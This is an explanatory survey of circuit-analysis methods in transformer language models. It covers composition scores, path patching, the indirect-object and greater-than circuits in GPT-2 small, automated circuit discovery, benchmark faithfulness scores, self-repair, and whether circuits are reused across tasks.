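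Another measure divides the rank of the product of the two heads' matrices by the rank of the earlier head's matrix. The result is 1 if the later head preserves everything the earlier one writes and 0 if it preserves nothing. Nearly every pair of heads in a trained model would score 1, because directions almost never line up so exactly that one is lost completely.

Scoring the components separately helps more. In the example with equally strong components, the one that forms the connection scores 0.125 against the whole later head, while the other 63 each score about 0.036.

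### Finding the channels in GPT-2 small

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested both versions on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary-and-John sentences. In that circuit, duplicate-token heads detect the repeated "John", inhibition heads pass the signal on, and mover heads copy "Mary". Experiments had already established these connections, but when the score was computed from whole matrices, the connected pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues add that earlier work had also found the score very noisy outside toy models.

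Splitting the matrices into components made some of the connections visible. One of the 64 components of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average component for composition with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two dominant components, through which it composes with the values of the inhibition heads.

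Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to test whether the model used these components. They set one component at a time to zero and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing an inhibition head's highest-scoring component generally cut this difference by 7–14%. Removing head 7.3's component had little effect on its own, so the test supported only three of the four inhibition heads.

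The signal passed through components other than each head's strongest, so an analyst who looked only at where each head writes most strongly would have missed the connection. The difference in attention normally averaged about 0.7. It fell to about 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its highest-scoring component, and to 0.04 when each kept only the component with the largest singular value.

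The signal concerned the order of the names. Merullo and colleagues could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which one was repeated, by scaling one component's output up or down. They also patched the inhibition components between minimally different sentences, which removed 97.5% of the average logit difference favoring the correct name but switched the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

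They also used the score to look for connections nobody had described. Starting from a component of inhibition head 7.9, they recovered much of the known circuit from the weights. When they searched for other components that compose with mover head 9.9, they found one in head 8.3 with a very high score, but removing that component changed the mover head's preference on the Mary-and-John sentences by less than 0.01.

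The connection from 8.3 may still be real. This head seems to attend to words that would fit as a continuation. For example, it attends strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but not from "drinking". When Merullo and colleagues changed the signal from 8.3 on ordinary text, the mover head's attention shifted slightly on average, though inconsistently across examples. A high score can reflect a connection that the model uses for a different task, and the weights don't identify the task.

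### Adding the input

To find out which components matter on a particular sentence, Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the decomposition to attention scores. If a head's QK matrix has components s_k a_k b_kᵀ, then its score between positions i and j is:

score(i, j) = Σ_k s_k (a_k·x_i)(b_k·x_j)

A component contributes a lot only if the stream at i contains its query direction and the stream at j contains its key direction. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms that sum to zero or less as noise. If the terms were 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four would sum to zero, leaving 9 and 5 as the signal.

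They ran GPT-2 small on 256 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and looked at heads that put more than half their attention on one token. The signal usually contained 20 or fewer of the 64 components, and often just two or three. The scores were similarly sparse on unrelated text. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six components when it attended strongly to one token and a completely different set when it did not, a change that a measure based only on weights cannot detect.

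The number of components a head used also varied with its function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens. Induction heads also have to match tokens, which may explain why Merullo and colleagues had found no component with a standout score for the K-composition between head 4.11 and an induction head. A connection spread over many directions can still raise the score of the whole matrix, which may be why 4.11 ranked first in Wang's K-composition scores for the induction heads.

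Franco and Crovella next measured how much each earlier head had written along the signal directions. Inhibition head 8.6 stood out as a contributor to the mover heads only with the filtering, because otherwise so many heads appeared to contribute that they obscured the known connections. Franco and Crovella then traced the connections back from three mover heads and kept the most frequent ones. Of the remaining heads, 52% belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and these made up 69% of that circuit. Some of the others may be real additions, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and contributes to 4.11 and 8.6.

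Interventions gave stronger evidence than this overlap. When Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal for one connection, the model did worse at the task for almost all the connections they tested, and strengthening the signal generally made it do better. The changes were tiny. At the later head's input, the original and changed stream vectors generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so the signal would hardly show up in a comparison of whole vectors.

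Working with actual inputs also makes it possible to account for layer normalisation, which rescales signals by an amount that depends on the input. The weights alone therefore don't determine how large a signal will be when it reaches the later head. Franco and Crovella included the scaling that the model had applied to each token.

### From components to causes of attention

A signal can add a lot to an attention score without changing where the head attends. If it adds 5 to the score of every available token, the softmax gives the same weights. Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore looked for the signals that cause a head to attend to one token rather than another, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the aim as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest space they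 write to, without which the attention would not have occurred. They approximated the softmax by subtracting the average score of the other tokens from the score of the chosen one. This let them trace a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model.

The approximation had a cost. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report that it brought spurious components into the circuits. Their revised method, ACC++, pairs every earlier component with every singular direction and ranks the pairs by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight. It then removes the highest-ranked pairs one after another, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the Mary-and-John task the average circuit became much smaller:

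| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. ACC++ also covers models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. Merullo and colleagues could not compute clean Q- and K-composition scores for these models, because with the rotation no single fixed QK matrix describes a head. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead, which leaves a single matrix to decompose.

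Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal based on the texts in which it was strongest, and tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive because a language model also judged the fit.

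In GPT-2 small, the signals into mover head 9.9 depended on the order of the names. When the correct name came second, the head responded to a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, more general signals about sentence structure replaced that feature. The head's composition scores are the same for both orders because they are computed from the weights, which don't change with the input.

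ACC++ defines a cause by its effect on attention, which is a weaker test than an effect on the model's answer. On the Mary-and-John task, Franco and colleagues also removed subsets of the signals, which often measurably changed the model's performance. The threshold for attention is a rule of thumb. An MLP block can appear in a circuit as the source of a signal, but the method does not trace what caused the block to produce it.

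## How do experiments show which parts of a trained model work together?

Researchers test whether a particular connection affects the model's answer by changing what passes along it and checking whether the answer changes. Composition scores and ACC++ cannot establish such an effect.

Every later head and MLP block in GPT-2 small can read the output of inhibition head 7.9. If an experimenter patches the whole head, replacing its output for all of them, and the model stops answering "Mary", the result shows that the head matters but not which later component needed its output. To test an edge, which connects the head to one later component, the experimenter has to change the head's output for that component only.

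### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. In one example, the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of mover head 9.9. The method uses the original sentence about Mary and John and a counterfactual one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bruce gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer.

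1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give head 7.9 the output it had on the counterfactual one. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and recompute the MLP blocks.
3. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the model on the original sentence a last time and replace only that query. Everything after head 9.9 responds as usual.
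5. Measure how much the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" has shrunk.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 closes the indirect routes, such as the one from 7.9 to 9.9 through a head in layer 8. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so an edge in this circuit can include some MLP processing on the way. Without the MLP blocks and layer normalisation, the new query would be

q′ = q + W_Q (s′ − s)

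where s is what head 7.9 wrote on the original sentence and s′ is what it wrote on the counterfactual one. Path patching thus changes one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, and changes it for one reader only.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider two layers f₀ and f₁ that each add their output to their input:

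G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network, so one can give each path its own copy:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Putting the counterfactual input in x₃ and the original input in the other three places tests whether the second layer uses the first layer's output. If it doesn't, the final output stays the same. Patching f₀ as a node could not test this, because f₀'s output also reaches the final output directly, through x₁.

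Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model running on web text. An account scores 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token and 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The claim that the heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head scored 53.3%. The claims that their queries and values depend only on the token at their own position scored 48.7% and 64.1%, and all three claims together scored 28.2%. Also allowing first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position (and, for the keys, the token before) raised the combined score to 48.6%. So the textbook mechanism is only part of what these induction heads do on web text.

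### The indirect-object circuit

The Mary-and-John task is called indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues traced its circuit backwards from the logits. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits at the final "to". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 pushed the output towards "Mary", while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. The first three are the mover heads, which put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' OV circuits. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

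They then patched paths into the mover heads' queries, which led to the inhibition heads, and repeated the procedure from there. The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Feed | Through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | the token after the first "John" | first "John" | induction heads | keys |
| Duplicate-token (3) | second "John" | first "John" | inhibition heads | values, keys |
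| Induction (4) | second "John" | the token after the first "John" | inhibition heads | values, keys |
| Inhibition (4) | final "to" | second "John" | mover heads | queries |
| Mover (3) | final "to" | "Mary" | logits | – |
| Negative mover (2) | final "to" | "Mary" | logits, against "Mary" | – |
| Backup mover (8) | final "to" | varies | logits, mostly when the movers are missing | – |

The circuit therefore uses Q-, K- and V-composition. The connections into the inhibition heads' values matter most at that stage. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads, whose attention patterns are less clear, act through the keys instead.

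The induction heads' output here carries information to the inhibition heads that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred, instead of doing the usual job of promoting the token that followed the first "John". To separate the effects of name and position information, Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. When they reversed the position signal and kept the name signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. When they kept the position signal and used an unrelated name signal, it fell only to 2.45. The logit differences for the six combinations they tried fit the formula 2.31 p + 0.99 n quite well, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and n is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. The larger weight on position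 agrees with what Merullo and colleagues later found by editing single components.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. They also checked that no head in the circuit was unnecessary. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, so that then removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

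The account also predicts that repeating "Mary" as well as "John" will cause errors, because the model could no longer find the answer by detecting which name repeats. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

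### How small can the circuit be?

A transformer trained only on indirect object identification needs far fewer heads for the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces each sentence to a start token, three names and a separator. The model should answer with the name that appears only once, so "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary". Six names give 60 possible sequences. The model's residual stream has eight dimensions.

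With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer it was always right. The first head attends to both names in the opening pair and roughly writes the sum of their vectors. The second roughly writes the right name minus the wrong one. When the outputs add up in the residual stream, the wrong name cancels:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

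The two heads' roles overlap slightly, as the second head also writes a little of the sum. But neither head reads the other's output, so the task in this form doesn't require composition between heads.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and this one did use composition. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from the input to the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and from the input to the keys by 27%.

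Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be complicated because those models have to do many tasks. That is plausible, but the small models differ from GPT-2 small in their task as well as their training. Names always appear in the same positions in the small models' sequences, whereas GPT-2 small has to find them in 15 sentence templates. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the two heads could handle a pair of names that never appeared together in training.

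### Heads that feed MLP blocks

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small in which MLP blocks perform the main computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues subtracted the total probability of the invalid two-digit years from that of the valid ones. The difference averaged 81.7%.

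*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The experiments replace activations along chosen paths with those from a counterfactual sentence whose start year ends in 01. Nearly every end year is valid after 01, so a component that receives this input pushes the model towards years that are too early for the original sentence. Patching direct paths to the logits identifies MLP blocks 8 to 11 and one attention head. An MLP block at the last position cannot look back at "32", so attention heads have to bring that information there. Patching the paths into the MLP blocks identifies seven heads in layers 5 to 9, which attend to the start year and write information about it at the last position.

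The blocks also feed one another. To measure how much, Hanna and colleagues patched each block's direct path to the logits and, separately, its paths through later MLP blocks:

| MLP block | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching paths through later blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Block 8 mainly produces output that blocks 9 to 11 use, and blocks 9 to 11 raise the scores of the valid years. Block 11 has no later block to feed.

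Most of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 can be patched one at a time with almost no effect. No single neuron could compute "greater than", because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the output years, and the right pattern depends on the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of "greater than".

When everything outside the circuit's paths received the 01 sentences, the model still reached 72.7%, about 89% of the original figure. When the circuit received the 01 sentences and the rest of the model received the normal ones, the figure was −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones. What the blocks compute from the start year is less certain. Their input vectors are ordered by year, but removing the dimensions that carry this order changed performance very little.

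Tests on edges have since found other circuits that need both attention heads and MLP blocks. When Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences from only a few sources, the models memorised those sources. Each model represents which source a sequence came from and uses this to adjust its later predictions. The circuit for this involves both attention layers and both MLP blocks.

### Automating the search

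Patching by hand takes a long time, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time by replacing each edge's value with the one it would carry on a counterfactual input. It then compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves that edge out permanently.

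On the year task, Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand all 68 edges that ACDC kept. But researchers have to choose the threshold, and in one case the result changed with the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. Each test also needs a separate run of the model, which takes a lot of compute in GPT-2 small and is impractical in models with millions of edges.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the runs with an estimate. Let L be the measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and let e be the vector that an edge carries. The effect of patching the edge is approximately:

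L(patched) − L(original) ≈ (e_counterfactual − e_original)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes with e at e's original value. Multiplying it by the full change in e gives the predicted change in L. Two forward passes compute the edge values and one backward pass computes all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of edges. Edge attribution patching scores every edge this way and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

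The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly. Suppose that moving an edge's value a fraction λ of the way to its counterfactual value changes L by 2λ − λ². The slope at λ = 0 is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2, but fully patching the edge (λ = 1) changes L by 1. Syed and colleagues found curves of this general shape for some edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained little of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large overall. KL divergence can't be used with this method because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all the gradients there are zero.

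Even so, edge attribution patching recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It can rank the important edges well enough even when it misestimates the sizes of their effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using it first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

A later variant, EAP-IG, accounts for the curvature by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and counterfactual inputs or activations. In the example above, the slope at λ is 2 − 2λ. Its average between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is 1, which equals the true change.

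### Scores on a common benchmark

Agreement with a hand-found circuit is an awkward standard, since the people who found it may have missed something. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure instead how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Their faithfulness score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the full model has a gap of 3.5, the fully patched one −3.5 and the circuit 2.8, then f is 6.3/7, or 0.9.

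Because f depends on the allowed circuit size, Mueller and colleagues compute it for sizes from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on the benchmark. These are some of the CMD scores on its private test set, where ARC is a set of school science questions:

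| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
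| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

The last row shows a competition entry that calculated each edge's score on repeated resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. It did well in most settings but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Results on the two most studied tasks are already almost as good as this measure allows, even in a model with 8 billion parameters. The science questions remain harder, and on them the averaged gradients of EAP-IG are no better than the plain estimate.

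CPR, by contrast, is higher the more strongly circuits favor the right answer. A score above 1 means that, on average over sizes, the circuits favor it more strongly than the full model does. The best score for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task was 2.43, from an entry that averages four methods. A circuit can outscore the full model by leaving out components like the negative mover heads, which makes it a poorer description of the model.

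All these scores concern where a behaviour is located. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what the located parts do still largely requires human analysis.

### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three mover heads, the backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The negative mover heads also became less negative, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed the output towards "Mary". Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

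Because of self-repair, one can't predict the effect of removing several components together by adding up the effects of removing each alone. Suppose one head raises the correct token's logit by 3, and a second head does the same but only when the first is inactive. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. An analyst who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

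One response is to hold the other heads at their original outputs. Wang and colleagues did this when they patched the direct path from a mover head to the logits, so the backup heads could not compensate. This measures the head's direct contribution, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the head were removed. When the patched edge ends earlier in the model, later components can still compensate and hide part of the effect, because the last run of path patching recomputes everything after the receiver.

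The other response is to remove many heads together. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it stays close to the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit's logit difference differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit's 26 heads don't include.

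This test also shows how little we can conclude from a faithfulness score alone. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without backup or negative movers, came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. But the simpler circuit failed the test on the random sets and whole groups for which the larger circuit had passed.

Effects can also fail to add for reasons other than backup heads. In the induction experiment of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, three claims left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the behaviour unexplained when tested separately, a total of about 134%, but 71.8% when tested together. Two things could produce this difference without backup heads. A softmax makes the effect of one change depend on the others, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

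### When the score depends on the ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is simple, but later components may rely on their average value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used averages over sentences with three different names. One name repeats in every Mary-and-John sentence, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name repeats, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

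A counterfactual input has the advantage of producing activations that can really occur, but it also determines what the circuit has to explain. Mueller and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues, say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to account for choosing the right name over a random name, not for producing the right name in the first place.

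The choice of replacement values can change which circuit a method finds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros, but did poorly with counterfactual activations. Arad and colleagues tested edge attribution patching in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They report a CMD of 0.03 when the method used counterfactual activations to find the circuit, 0.29 when it used averages, and 0.30 with "optimal" ablation, which uses constants chosen to disturb the model as little as possible.

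The benchmark also used counterfactual activations to evaluate the circuits, which gives an advantage to the method that searches with them, so these three figures don't show that counterfactual activations are best. The order was reversed on the benchmark's model that was trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means the method ranks every true edge above every false one, average activations scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual activations 0.73.

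Mueller and colleagues address this problem by fixing one counterfactual for each input, so that all methods are tested the same way. Scores within the benchmark are then comparable, but older results still aren't. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is a ratio of logit differences, measured with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages and all MLP blocks intact. The 89% for the year circuit is a ratio of probability differences, measured with counterfactual input to everything off the circuit's paths, including most of the MLP blocks. The second test is much harder to pass, and we can't use the two percentages to judge which circuit is the better explanation.

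## Do different tasks reuse and combine the same circuits?

If circuits behave like modules, an analyst should find the same circuit in different tasks and be able to join two circuits to perform a new task. If every task has its own circuit, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Finding the same heads in two tasks does not show that circuits are modular, because the heads may do a different job in each. Even heads that do the same job in both tasks may not form a unit that works when joined to another circuit.

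### Two tasks with mostly the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the Mary-and-John task with their Colored Objects task, which looks quite different. The Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three other objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, and first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has much the same indirect-object circuit as GPT-2 small.

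Path patching showed that the model finds the colour in a similar way. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has occurred before. Content-gatherer heads bring this information to the last position, where mover heads copy a colour to the output. The main difference is that content-gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the right colour, whereas in the other task inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name.

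The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover head are only in the Mary-and-John circuit, and three content-gatherer heads are only in the colour circuit.

We shouldn't expect 78% for an arbitrary pair of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task for its apparent similarity to the other one. They also traced circuits for the year task and for naming a country's capital, and reported overlaps of only 17–25%. But half or more of the parts in those circuits are MLP blocks. The first two circuits contain none, because the researchers patched only paths between attention heads. Counting heads alone gives a higher overlap:

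| Task | Heads | MLP blocks | Heads shared with Mary-and-John | Heads shared with Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Capital city | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The overlap between the original two tasks also shrank in larger models. When heads were ranked by their direct effect on the answer, the two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But even in GPT-2 XL, four of the top Mary-and-John heads acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model may have many heads that can do the same job, and different tasks may rely on different ones.

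### Parts that every task needs

A high overlap might only mean that a model needs certain parts for everything it does. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with relevance patching.

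The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of parts they shared divided by the number of distinct parts across both. (By this measure, the 25 shared heads out of 32 give 0.78.) When Li and Subramani applied the two search methods to the same task, the circuits overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

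In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one attends mostly to the start token, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. The objection about generic parts therefore applies most clearly to whole MLP blocks. It means that overlap alone can't show that two tasks share an algorithm, but it doesn't refute the 78% figure, which counts only heads.

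Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 27–29 points more than ablating another task's neurons. But the neurons varied between examples of the same task. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG medians). *Weight Patching* (2026) also found limited overlap across six instruction-following tasks in their most important heads and neurons. Restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one task usually helped that task most, but it also helped the others somewhat.

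### Do shared heads do the same job?

Merullo and colleagues tested whether they could use what they knew about one task to fix the model's errors on the other. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours listed. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. If these heads work as they do in the Mary-and-John circuit, making them attend to the wrong colours should steer the mover heads away from those colours.

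The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to put half of their attention on each of the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. They had to know the right answer to do this, so the result doesn't measure what the model could achieve unaided. Changing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1%, but this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so that gain reveals little about the rest of the circuit.

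The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as the Mary-and-John circuit predicts. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. This part of the circuit, at least, seems to work the same way on very different inputs.

In other cases, a head's effects change with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters facts about which arrows connect three points, A, B and C. They instructed the models to determine either whether the arrows A→B and B→C were both present or whether there was a direct arrow A→C. They then slightly changed one head's output and measured how later parts of the model responded. In the smallest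 model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when only the instruction changed.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also switched the task by adding a vector to the activations in an early layer. The written instruction was about fact 1, but the vector made the model read fact 2. When the two facts required different answers, the model switched its answer on all 512 prompts. Two heads they tracked now responded mainly to fact 2. In Gemma, fact 2's share of these heads' responses rose by 79 and 97 percentage points.

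Whether the function of these heads changed depends on how one describes it. If a head's function is to pass on whichever fact is relevant, it does the same job before and after the switch. The change in how one head affects another is harder to attribute to the choice of description, but its size varies between models. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response to a change in an earlier one, using either measurements from the current task state or an average over both states. Predictions from the state-specific measurements had 53.6% less squared error than those from the average in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. The two heads were also a small part of the mechanism, since restoring either head's old output reversed less than 2% of the shift in the answer.

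Other recent work has found that a head can do different jobs in different tasks, and that separate sets of heads can have a job in common. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of a class of heads tied to a given task were the same for two styles of prompt, and that these heads produced the same outputs for both. But a head that served different tasks often seemed to produce different outputs for each. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies how models tend to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effect carried over from one kind of relation to another.

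### Joining two circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) merged pairs of circuits to see whether they can be combined. They trained a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. The encoder reads the whole input, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time. For example, given A B C D, echo produces A B C D D, repeat produces A B C D A B C D, reverse produces D C B A, swap produces D B C A and shift produces B C D A.

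For each operation, the method trains a mask that keeps some individual activations in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers and replaces the rest with their average over examples of the operation. Training favours masks that keep few activations but match the full model's predictions. On small transformers compiled from known programs, the method recovered every neuron of the true circuit.

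Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of the activations found in either circuit. The figure was 36–42% for reverse, swap and shift, yet these three circuits did worse on other operations than circuits with less overlap did. Copying gave the clearest sign of a shared function. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could all copy a string, though the copy circuit could not do their tasks.

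Mondorf and colleagues then formed unions, which keep every activation that either circuit keeps. These are some of the accuracies:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat + reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
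| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The result for echo is striking because neither circuit could do it alone. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a region where the model can perform a different operation. They see this as a sign of some modularity.

But the union doesn't compose the two operations. Applying repeat and reverse to A B C D, in either order, gives D C B A D C B A, which is not what echo produces. The full model already performs echo with 99.9% accuracy, and the union keeps more of that model than either circuit alone, so it may simply have regained an ability that the separate masks removed. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would test this.

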